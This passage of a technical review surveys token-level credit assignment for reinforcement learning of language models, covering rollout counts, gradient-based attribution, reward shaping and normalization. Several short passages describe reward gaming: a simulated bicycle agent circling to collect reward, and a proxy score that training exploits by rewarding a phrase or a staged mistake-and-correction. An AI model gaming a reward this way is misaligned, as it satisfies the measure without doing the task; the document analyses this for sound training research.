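Token ablation with a fixed suffix takes far less compute. It needs one forward pass for each altered token, so the model processes at most 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million tokens and generates none. Processing existing tokens is also faster than generating new ones, because the model can process them in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. The resulting answer likelihood has no sampling noise, but it captures only the token's direct effect on the answer.

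### How well do repeated measurements agree?

Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured the noise by running the same experiment twice in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator where a model types commands to complete household tasks. At each of 172 turns, Zhang compared the command that a 7-billion-parameter model had given with four alternatives, and let the model continue from each. This gives a necessity score for a whole turn, with the suffix regenerated. Scores from two independent sets of 16 continuations per command had a correlation of 0.74. When the first set used only one continuation per command, the correlation was 0.24.

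The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose much less, from 0.24 to 0.33. This suggests that a few large effects appeared in both sets, but the many small ones were ordered differently. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

The results in *ForkGRPO* (2026) are more optimistic. It trains diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On grade-school problems, estimates from two continuations agreed with estimates from 32 about whether a value rose or fell in 74 percent of cases, and estimates from eight agreed in 92 percent. However, the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations, which inflates the agreement. The reported error in the values also fell by two thirds between four and eight continuations, whereas sampling theory predicts a fall of about a third.

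Even 256 rollouts per prefix can be too few to score single tokens. *VinePPO* treated the average of 256 rollouts as the true value of a prefix when checking its value estimates. That average has a standard error of up to 0.03. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 0.044, which is nearly as large as an effect of 0.05.

### Getting more out of each rollout

For a token that the model was likely to write, rollouts can be used more efficiently. The advantage equals $(1-p)(V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{other}})$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token and is known exactly. We can therefore estimate $V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{other}}$ by sampling some rollouts with the token and some with it banned, then multiply the result by $1-p$. This also multiplies the standard error by $1-p$, which is small when the token is likely.

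In the discount example, the minus sign had a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of 0.0095. Measuring that advantage directly, as 0.99 minus 0.9805, would take about 1,300 rollouts for each of the two success rates. Distinguishing the success rate with the minus sign (0.99) from the rate with an alternative (0.04) takes only a few. This comparison saves few rollouts for tokens that the model was unlikely to write.

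Using the same random numbers on both sides of the comparison also reduces the number of samples needed. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) recommended this for reinforcement learning in general because it greatly reduces the variance of the difference. It presumably helps less for text, since the shared numbers soon stop lining up with corresponding tokens on the two sides.

### Why smaller units need more rollouts

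In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) argue that tokens are an inefficient unit for rollout-based credit. Their argument starts from a step of $m$ tokens that changes the success rate by $A_{\text{step}}$. The changes at the individual tokens, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, add up to this total. If the credit is spread evenly, each token's change is

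$$\delta_j = \frac{A_{\text{step}}}{m}$$

The number of rollouts grows with one over the square of the effect, so the ratio between the two units is

$$\frac{n_{\text{token}}}{n_{\text{step}}} = \frac{2/\delta_j^2}{2/A_{\text{step}}^2} = m^2$$

Scoring a step's $m$ tokens separately also means estimating $m$ times as many scores, so the total number of rollouts is $m^3$ times as high. Suppose a step of 20 tokens raises the success rate by 0.2, with each token contributing 0.01. Detecting the step's effect takes 50 rollouts per side, while detecting one token's effect takes 20,000 per side. Scoring all 20 tokens therefore takes 8,000 times as many rollouts as scoring the step.

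He and Li derive the same scaling from Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees the correct sign with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ if

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

For an effect of 0.05 and an error probability of 5 percent, this gives about 2,950 rollouts. The number is higher than 800 because it is a worst-case guarantee.

He and Li acknowledge that the argument fails when one token causes the whole effect. If a single wrong digit causes the full change of 0.2, 50 rollouts per side are enough to detect it. The token can also be found without testing all 20. Estimating the value in the middle of the step shows which half contains the jump, and repeating this on that half finds the token in about five tests.

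Token scores can also be easier to estimate than the step's score. In the notebook trace, the false product lowered the prefix value by 0.3 and the word "No" raised it by 0.4. A step that contains both has a net effect of 0.1, which takes 200 rollouts per side to estimate, while the effect of the false product alone takes about 22.

Credit probably isn't spread evenly in most cases, because models write most tokens with near certainty and such tokens can hardly change the prefix value. If only three of the 20 tokens were uncertain, nearly all of the effect would have to come from those three. The penalty per score would then be closer to 9 than to 400, and the other 17 tokens would need no rollouts.

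He and Li also object that token credit depends on wording and tokenization. Tokenizers can split "indivisible" in different ways, and "but" is a different token with a capital letter or a leading space. Splitting the same sentence differently divides the same total credit differently. This matters for interpreting the scores or comparing them between models, but it matters less for training, because the policy being trained has one tokenizer and its actions are that tokenizer's tokens.

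Step boundaries can also be unreliable. He and Li asked their models to write numbered step headings. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 99.6 percent of traces, but a small Gemma model did so in only 75.4 percent.

### Scoring spans instead of tokens

The simplest way to reduce sampling is to group tokens into spans. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) points out that the compute needed for sampling is proportional to the number of points at which one estimates a value. Cutting the 1,000-token trace into ten spans and sampling 50 rollouts at the start of each takes 275,000 generated tokens instead of 25 million. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes spans as a compromise between PPO's token-level credit and GRPO's single score.

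Scoring whole spans loses detail within each span, and dividing a span's score among its tokens by a fixed rule doesn't restore it. *ProCredit* (2026) tested such a rule with agents, gradually reducing the credit from the first token of each turn to the last. Giving each turn a single score did better by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one, but did not do better for a 35-billion-parameter one. The token version contained no new measurements, so these results aren't evidence against measuring credit for each token.

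### Estimating all the tokens from one gradient

The ablation itself can also be made cheaper. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, present a method called P2T, which scores tokens by their effect on a process reward model. Let $R(E)$ be that model's score for a reasoning step, where $E$ contains the embeddings of all tokens up to the end of the step. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input.) The influence of token $i$ is the drop in the score when a null token takes its place:

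$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

This is a necessity score with a fixed suffix, except that the outcome is a reward model's opinion of the step and not the final answer. Computing it directly takes one forward pass per token. P2T instead treats the replacement as a small move from the embedding $e_i$ to the null embedding $e_\varnothing$, and extends the slope of $R$ at $e_i$ in a straight line:

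$$R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_\varnothing - e_i)$$

Substituting this into the definition gives

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

As in MIST, one backward pass then covers every token.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the reward model's score is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and that removing a token moves the input to the curve from 5 to −1. The score drops from 0.99 to 0.27, a loss of 0.72, but the straight-line estimate of the loss is 0.04 because the curve is nearly flat at 5. Wu and colleagues divide each influence by the total for its step, which cancels any error that scales all the influences in that step by the same factor. It doesn't correct the errors that arise when tokens interact, as two statements of the same subtotal do.

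P2T then gives each token the reward of its step, $R_s$, plus a bonus in proportion to its share of the influence, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A} + R_s\left(1 + 0.5\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4% | 35.8% |
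| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 47.8% | 53.0% |

Part of the gain comes from using a trained reward model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving every token the plain reward of its step raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6 percent, and the token-level bonus added the remaining 3.2 points.

The bonus's large effect is puzzling. The shares in a step sum to one, so if 50 tokens have equal influence, each gets only 1 percent more than the step's reward. The formula also ignores the sign of the influence, so a token that lowered the score of a good step still gets a bonus. When Wu and colleagues used the sign, accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, although the sign should have helped if the influences measured contributions accurately. However, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of null token. The padding token gave 53.8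 percent, while a token that marks the end of a response gave 50.3 percent, no better than no bonus. Uneven credit alone did not help, so the influences must contain some useful information.

A similar shortcut works when the outcome is the model's own answer. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced one forward pass per masked token with a single backward pass, and average accuracy fell only from 53.7 to 53.2 percent.

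### Reusing the rest of the group

GRPO already samples several responses to each question, and Meng and Chen (2026), in *CRAFT*, use them in place of new rollouts. Their method trains agents with the help of a second copy of the policy that sees extra information, such as a hint or a successful attempt. For the token at position $t$ in response $j$, let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the log-probability from the hinted copy minus the log-probability from the ordinary policy. The credit at position $t$ of response $i$ is

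$$\hat{c}_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j \ne i} w_t^{(j)} \hat{A}_j - \hat{A}_i, \qquad w_t^{(j)} = \frac{\exp \Delta_t^{(j)}}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp \Delta_t^{(k)}}$$

The sum is an average of the other responses' advantages, with more weight on responses whose token at position $t$ was more likely under the hinted copy. It is meant to estimate how well response $i$ would have done if it had followed the hint at that point. The calculation requires generating no new text and almost no computation.

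But the other responses are a poor substitute for fresh rollouts, because position 50 may hold the discount in one response and the number of notebooks in another. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the estimate exactly matches the counterfactual for a particular response only at the first token, and that the match gets worse after that.

The credit also varies little from token to token. If a failed response has an advantage of −1 and three others have +1, +1 and −1, equal weights give a credit of 1.33. The credit rises to 1.6 if the hinted copy assigns three times the ordinary policy's probability to the token in the first of those three responses, and the same probability as the ordinary policy to the tokens in the other two. CRAFT then maps these credits into the range from −1 to 1, and with its default settings they become 0.997 and 0.999. The credit is also positive even though the response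 failed, and the printed loss function uses it to raise the probability of that response's tokens. GRPO's ordinary term lowers that probability about 50 times as strongly, so this may do little harm.

Meng and Chen report that a 3-billion-parameter model had a success rate on ALFWorld of 87.0 percent with the full method and 84.2 percent without the comparison between responses. On question answering with a search tool, the figures were 46.1 and 43.5 percent. The comparison seems to help, but probably not by identifying which tokens mattered, because the credit is so uniform.

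### Spending the rollouts on one segment

ProVer still samples fresh rollouts, but from only two points. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents that did household tasks in ALFWorld, shopped on a simulated website or searched for answers to questions. When fewer than half of a group's attempts succeed, a language-model judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a segment of at most four turns that may have decided the outcome. ProVer restores the situation just before and just after the segment and samples eight continuations from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the advantage of every token in the segment.

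ProVer therefore uses the judge only to choose which parts of the reasoning to test, and calculates the amount of credit from the rollouts. It increased the number of generated tokens by 2.4 to 16.8 percent, depending on the task. The table gives average scores over the three tasks.

| Training method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
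| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Rollouts at fixed segment boundaries | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row shows that more sampling is not enough by itself, and that the choice of segment also matters. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random for the larger model and verified them in the same way, the average was 59.7 percent, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Using a more capable judge instead of a small one did not improve the results.

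ProVer gives up coverage, since it provides no information about the rest of the attempt or about failed attempts, and its measurements are noisy. With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is up to 0.25. At a success rate of 0.5, a segment with no effect would show a positive difference about 40 percent of the time. Because ProVer ignores negative differences, these errors don't cancel, and such a segment would get an average bonus of about 0.1. A judge that usually picks useful segments reduces this problem, which may partly explain why random selection did so poorly.

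### Noise that averages out and errors that training can exploit

The figure of 800 rollouts per prefix applies to measuring what one particular token did. Training can use fewer, because a policy gradient adds up the credit from many tokens and many updates, and random errors in an unbiased score cancel. He and Li found that two rollouts per value at 500 sampled steps gave average effects close to those they had measured with 128 rollouts at 30,000 steps. With a fixed budget, a few rollouts at many prefixes are usually better than many rollouts at a few. Even a few rollouts per prefix take a lot of compute. In an equal-compute comparison, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that continuations used 91 percent of the generated tokens, which left enough for 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO.

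Averaging over more samples reduces random error in a score, but not systematic error in a proxy. Suppose a phrase has no effect on the success rate. If we estimate its effect with two rollouts per side, each score has a standard error of 0.5, but the average over 10,000 occurrences has a standard error of about 0.005. If a proxy such as the answer likelihood overscores the phrase by 0.1 every time, the average is still off by 0.1 after 10,000 occurrences. Training then rewards the phrase and makes it more common, and training on more data reinforces it further.

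Learned and likelihood-based scores can all have this problem. *VinePPO* found that PPO's critic often gave high ratings to prefixes with almost no chance of success. Jung and colleagues note that a model's judgments can also become less reliable as training changes the policy, because the policy starts to write text unlike anything that model has learned from. In He and Li's data, the change in the answer's likelihood over a step had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.25 with the change in success rate measured by rollouts. Sampling noise in the rollouts explains part of the mismatch, but the earlier examples of planning and doubt suggest that much of it is real disagreement between the two measures.

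A modest number of rollouts can reveal such errors, because estimating a phrase's average effect over many occurrences takes far less sampling than scoring each occurrence. To check whether a proxy overrates a phrase, one could sample two rollouts before and two after each of 500 occurrences. These 2,000 rollouts would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a proxy score that is 0.1 too high.

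## How do the scores enter the policy-gradient update?

Once the tokens have scores, the training algorithm needs a rule for turning them into an update. Plain GRPO multiplies the gradient at every token of a response by the same advantage, $\hat{A}$. Token-level credit replaces this number with a coefficient $C_t$ that varies from token to token. If $c_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scores count, the usual choices are:

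- **A reward at each token:** $C_t = \hat{A} + \lambda \sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k$
- **A bonus on the advantage:** $C_t = \hat{A} + \lambda c_t$
- **A credit weight:** $C_t = w_t \hat{A}$, where the weights $w_t$ usually average 1 over the response

The reward version contains a sum because reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, which the action may have helped cause. The bonus version uses only the token's own score.

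Suppose a correct response has four tokens and an advantage of 1. In the table, $c_t$ is the sum of the two scores, $\lambda$ is 1, and each token's weight is its $c_t$ divided by the average of 0.25.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Necessity | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient with a reward at each token | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
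| Coefficient with a bonus | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Coefficient with a weight | 0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Token 1 scored zero on both tests, but if each token's score is used as a reward, token 1 gets as much credit as token 2 because its credit includes all the later rewards. Over many samples this extra credit cancels, provided that token 1 doesn't affect the later scores. Using the score as a bonus leaves token 1 with the ordinary advantage, while using it as a weight removes token 1 from the update.

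A weight that multiplies the advantage can't change its sign unless the weight is negative, and it has no effect when every response in the group is correct, because the advantage is then zero. An added bonus can discourage a harmful token in a correct response, and it still provides a training signal when every response is correct. P2T (Wu and colleagues) and GRPO-VPS both add a bonus. *GRAIL* (2026) multiplies the advantage by a weight based on how sensitive the final answer is to each token's embedding, and *Beyond Uniform Credit* weights spans by how much masking them lowers the probability of the answer.

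### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Multiplying the two scores in the example gives 0, 0.15, 0 and 0, which become 0, 4, 0 and 0 after rescaling to an average of 1. Adding them gave 0, 3.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The product rewards only tokens that score high on both tests, while the sum also rewards those that score high on just one.

Multiplying the two scores gives no credit to tokens that repeat each other or only work together, even though these tokens together determine the answer. As in the earlier Shapley example, each such token scores 1 on one test and 0 on the other, so the product is 0. The sum is 1, which is twice the Shapley value.

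The product has a practical advantage over the sum because changing the units of either score doesn't affect it after rescaling. If all the necessity scores become ten times larger, the rescaled product stays the same, but the sum becomes almost a pure necessity score. Zhao and colleagues therefore normalized both scores before adding them in MIST, with weights of 0.6 for necessity and 0.4 for sufficiency. Their results were stable for necessity weights from 0.4 to 0.7. Negative scores have to be set to zero before multiplying, because otherwise a token that lowers the chance of success by both measures would get a positive product.

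*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another rule, for models that answer questions about images. It ranks a response's tokens by how much they depend on the image and, separately, on the question, then bases each token's weight on the lower of its two percentile ranks. If we rank the tokens in the four-token example by sufficiency and necessity instead, and give tied tokens their average rank, the weights are about 0.71, 1.88, 0.71 and 0.71. Using ranks prevents one extreme score from dominating the weights, but it also ignores the size of the scores, so a token that barely matters can get a high weight if the other tokens in the response matter even less.

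Few methods reward individual tokens for both sufficiency and necessity. Guo and colleagues do so within GRPO, in their work on hallucination in models that handle images. Most methods for text reasoning use only one of these scores or apply them to units larger than a token. MIST computes both scores for tokens but uses them to choose text for imitation, not as a reward. Yu and colleagues score steps, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defines causal importance and sufficiency for the whole trace. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) builds token-level advantages from a reward with two terms for each step, but neither term measures sufficiency or necessity. One favors steps whose answers stay stable under counterfactual changes, which could work against necessity, and the other favors enough variety for the strategy to transfer to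 new questions.

### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

A model trained with a reward at each token learns to maximize the expected value of the outcome reward plus the sum of the scores. The position of the rewards doesn't affect this goal. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that one reward for the whole response gives the same average gradient as separate token rewards that add up to it. At token $t$, the rewards split into those from earlier tokens and those from token $t$ onward:

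$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k<t} r_k + \sum_{k\ge t} r_k$$

The policy gradient needs only the second sum. The first sum depends only on text written before token $t$, so it cancels in expectation, like any other baseline, and one can use the total at every token.

He and colleagues conclude that GRPO and similar algorithms can already learn from token-level rewards, and that developers can focus on improving the reward for the whole response. This doesn't answer Mishra and colleagues' objection to identical advantages, which concerns the gradient from a single group rather than the average gradient. He and colleagues themselves derive a near-optimal baseline for reducing noise, which makes the coefficient equal to the change in prefix value. Their algorithm, TRePO, estimates these changes at some positions and interpolates between them.

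If only the total of the rewards matters, and not their position, a badly chosen total can teach the wrong behavior. In the reward-shaping lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment from 1998 in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent got a reward for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

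The same thing can happen with reasoning. Suppose we reward every rise in prefix value and ignore every fall. In the notebook trace from the first section, the rises after the false product add up to 0.8. The model would get only 0.5 for a trace that goes straight from 0.5 to 1.0, so it would get more reward for making a mistake and correcting it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation, and reward the change in it:

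$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Adding $F$ to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Conversely, any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some problems.

For text, the proof is short. The situations are prefixes, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is zero once the response has ended. The added rewards from token $t$ onward are then

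$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \big[\Phi(q, o_{\le k}) - \Phi(q, o_{<k})\big] = -\,\Phi(q, o_{<t})$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. What remains depends only on the text before token $t$, so it acts as a baseline. Potential-based rewards therefore can't change the average gradient, only the amount of noise. If the potential is the true prefix value, the coefficient becomes $R - V(q, o_{<t})$, which compares the outcome with what one could expect just before the token.

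The condition that the potential is zero at the end is easy to overlook. In the notebook trace, the likelihood of the correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.99. If a method only rewards the changes, the response gets an extra 0.89 for being confident of the right answer. To leave the goal unchanged, the method must also subtract 0.99 from the final token's reward. The shaping rewards then total −0.10 for every response to the question, whatever its text. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't make this subtraction, so the sum of its velocities acts as a second response-level reward.

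The theorem also requires the full sum of later rewards. A bonus that uses only the change in potential at the token itself is safe if the potential is the prefix value, because that change is then the advantage. The bonus adds another copy of the gradient that GRPO already follows on average. With any other potential, such as the answer likelihood in GRPO-VPS, the bonus can change what the model learns because the later rewards that would offset it are missing.

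Two process-reward methods use potentials explicitly. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) models the probability that the reasoning can still reach the correct answer, and derives step rewards from it with a discount of 1. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on length. If the original problem has no discount, the potential terms then don't fully cancel, and each segment leaves a penalty of $(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi$, which is largest when the model is already likely to succeed. This penalty encourages the model to finish, and *SHAPE* reports better results with fewer tokens, but it also changes the training objective.

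### What a credit weight does to the average gradient

If a token's weight depends only on the text before that token, the weight is the same for every token the model might write next. The update still favors the better choices at that position, but the weights give some positions more influence than others.

If the weight depends on the token itself, GRPO's baseline no longer cancels. Suppose a trace has reached a prefix value of 0.9 on a question the model gets right half the time, and the next word is either "So" or "Thus", which lead to equally good results. With either word, the average advantage is 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In plain GRPO the two equal pushes cancel. With a weight of 1.5 for "So" and 0.5 for "Thus", the average pushes are 1.2 and 0.4, so training makes "So" more common even though it is no better than "Thus". At a prefix with a below-average value, the same weights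 would make "So" less common. Subtracting the prefix value instead of the group mean would prevent this error, because both words would then have an average advantage of zero.

Even that is not enough if the weight depends on later text, as any necessity score computed from a finished trace does. Suppose a model can begin with "Let n = 12" or "There are 12", and succeeds half the time with each. Successful traces that define n tend to use it again, which gives the definition a weight of 1.5. Failed traces tend not to, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Its average credit is then 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the other opening always has a weight of 1, its average credit is zero. Training therefore favors defining n, although this doesn't raise the success rate.

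Rescaling the weights to average 1 over the response introduces the same dependence, because each token's weight then depends on the scores of all the others, including later ones. Keeping the total credit constant doesn't solve the problem. Each token's credit multiplies a different gradient, so redistributing a fixed total can still change the direction of the update. This applies to two recent methods. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds a token-level correction that averages zero over the reasoning, which leaves the response's average advantage unchanged. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reduces the credit of highly sensitive tokens and rescales the rest to keep the original total.

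Random weights can avoid this. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, save computation by updating the model on only some of the tokens in each response. The software includes token $t$ with probability $p_t$ and divides its contribution by $p_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{m_t}{p_t}, \qquad m_t = 1 \text{ with probability } p_t \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Every token has an average weight of 1, so the average gradient is exactly that of GRPO. A token with an inclusion probability of 0.25 gets a weight of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The product rule differs in that it gives the 4 to the same kind of token every time, although its weights of 0, 4, 0 and 0 may look similar in a single update.

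Including each token with probability one half saves little computation in the forward pass, because the model must still read all the earlier text. Sang and colleagues therefore prefer to cut each response at a random point and train on the part before it, giving later tokens larger weights because they are included less often. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced peak memory by 18 percent and the time for forward and backward passes by 29 percent, with accuracy similar to full GRPO. Always keeping the first half would also save computation, but the model would never learn from its final steps. Random selection makes the gradient noisier, and including tokens with probability $p$ increases its typical size by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{p}$.

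Sang and colleagues' proof allows a different inclusion probability for each token, so causal scores could set those probabilities. The scores would then save computation without changing the goal, and would no longer determine how much credit a token gets on average.

### Comparing a token with the policy's other choices

Necessity scores with a regenerated suffix also change the average gradient, for a reason that has nothing to do with later text. Suppose the score compares the written token with whatever else the policy might have written. Earlier, we saw that the advantage equals $(1-p)$ times this difference, where $p$ is the token's probability. Dividing both sides by $1-p$ gives

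$$N_t = V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{other}} = \frac{A_t}{1-p}$$

For a token with a probability of 0.99, the necessity score is 100 times the advantage, but the resulting update is much smaller than that factor suggests because the gradient of the log-probability is very small for such a token. If the model has only two possible tokens, using necessity as credit doubles the average gradient.

With three or more candidates, the direction of the update can change. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits to probabilities. The average push on a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between its credit and the average credit at that position. Here are three invented candidates for the product in the notebook problem.

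| Token | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Necessity | Push from advantage | Push from necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.045 | +0.088 |
| thirty-six | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.0025 | −0.018 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.048 | −0.070 |

Rewarding necessity makes the model's most common wording even more common at the expense of equally good rare ones. For example, "thirty-six" is as good as "36", and the advantage encourages both, but rewarding necessity discourages "thirty-six". The alternative to "thirty-six" is nearly always "36", which also succeeds, so "thirty-six" looks unnecessary. "36" looks important because its alternatives include 38 half the time.

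A method from 2017 shows how to compare alternatives without this bias. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained teams of agents to control units in the video game StarCraft. The team gets a single reward, so the method, COMA, has to work out how much each agent contributed. It compares the agent's action $u$ with the average over all the actions that agent could have taken, while holding the other agents' actions $\mathbf{u}^-$ fixed:

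$$A(s, u, \mathbf{u}^-) = Q(s, u, \mathbf{u}^-) - \sum_{u'} \pi(u')\, Q(s, u', \mathbf{u}^-)$$

COMA's baseline averages over the agent's possible actions, including the one it took, so the baseline doesn't depend on that action and cancels from the expected gradient. For a single token, COMA's formula is the change in prefix value. The necessity score leaves the actual token out of the average, which makes the baseline depend on that token and introduces the factor $1/(1-p)$.

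COMA builds on the older idea of difference rewards, which replace an agent's action with a fixed default. This also leaves the goal unchanged, because the default doesn't depend on what the agent did. The equivalent for text would be to compare every token at a position with the same substitute, such as 38, even when the model itself wrote 38. Necessity tests usually substitute a token that differs from the one in the trace, such as the policy's next most likely choice, so they use different baselines for different tokens. Foerster and colleagues add that it is often unclear which default to choose.

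COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed when it evaluates one agent's action. Its StarCraft agents act at the same time, so one agent's choice doesn't influence the others' at that step. The method doesn't carry over to a reasoning trace with a fixed suffix, because a token affects the answer largely through the text that follows it.

### Tokens in wrong answers

For an incorrect response, we must choose which answer the necessity score refers to. Suppose a model writes "12 × 3 = 36. 36 − 4 = 31" and gets an advantage of −1. The score can measure how much the probability of the wrong answer, 31, or the right answer, 32, depends on a token. The numbers in the table are invented. Each score is an answer's probability when the token is kept minus its probability when the token is replaced with an alternative, with the suffix regenerated.

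| Token | Necessity for 31 | Multiplied by −1 | Necessity for 32 | Multiplied by −1 | Added to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 31 | 0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −1.90 |

If the score refers to the wrong answer, multiplying it by the advantage works as intended and puts most of the penalty on the mistake. If it refers to the right answer, the same multiplication discourages the correct product and encourages the wrong subtraction. That score already has the correct sign, so it should be added to the advantage instead.

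Scores for the wrong answer can also be misleading, because a token can be necessary for that answer without being a mistake. The model would almost never answer 31 if it started from 21 notebooks instead of 12, so the 12 could get a high score too, especially if the score is a log-likelihood. Discouraging the 12 would make the model less likely to copy the question correctly.

Several methods avoid the choice by using token or causal scores only in correct responses. *CRoS* (2026) rewards whole traces for their causal effect on the answer, but only when the response is correct. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) increases the credit of "core" tokens in correct responses. The method for image questions that takes the lower of two ranks applies the full penalty to every token of a disfavored response.

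This is simple, but it penalizes filler in wrong responses without rewarding it in correct ones. Suppose a filler token gets a weight of 0 in correct responses and 1 in wrong ones, and half the responses are correct. Its average credit is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, although it has no effect on the answer. A token with a weight of 3.2 in correct responses and 1 in wrong ones averages +1.1. The model therefore learns to write less filler where it can, which may be welcome but has little to do with accuracy.

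### Normalization, clipping and constants

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it matters whether the scores are added before or after that step. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages would normally be zero. But if each response's total score is added to its reward before normalizing, and those totals are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the advantages become +1.73 and three times −0.58. A difference of 0.1 in a noisy score then produces the same advantages as if one response had been right and the other three wrong.

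Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, explain why this is more than a problem of scale. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. Because this function is nonlinear, adding a term to the reward before the division is not equivalent to adding it to the objective afterward. Adding it to the reward also merges all the token-level information into one number per response. For their own term, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, they calculate the advantage from the outcome alone and then subtract, at each token, the sum of the penalties from that token onward. It makes sense to add causal rewards in the same order, after the outcome advantage has been calculated.

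Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, likewise normalize outcome, process and format rewards separately. They also warn that adding up step rewards along a response can affect how long the model's responses become. If every token scores 0.01, a response of 2,000 tokens earns 20 and one of 1,000 tokens earns 10, so the model learns to write more. If the scores are mostly negative, it learns to stop early. They correct for this by dividing the total by the response's length. *CRoS* handles differences in scale by ranking the correct responses in a group instead of using their raw scores.

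Dividing by length can cause trouble when it applies to the whole update. Many versions of GRPO average over the tokens of each response, so a token in a long response counts for less. *PORTool* (2025), a paper on models that use tools, proves that this can reduce the probability of a step that every correct response needs. Suppose the step appears in one correct response of 1,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 300 tokens each, while a fourth response of 3,000 tokens is wrong and lacks the step. The two short responses lower the step's probability about twice as strongly as the correct one raises it. Discouraging the fourth response raises it slightly, but not enough to offset the decrease. Dividing by the same constant for every response would avoid this.

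The scores also depend on the model's parameters, because the model supplies the answer probabilities. If the gradient flowed through the scores, training could raise a token's score by changing how the model reacts to that token, without improving the choice of tokens. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the scores as constants when the gradient is computed. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) applies one to its weights, which compare a token's probability when the prompt includes feedback on the mistake and when it doesn't.

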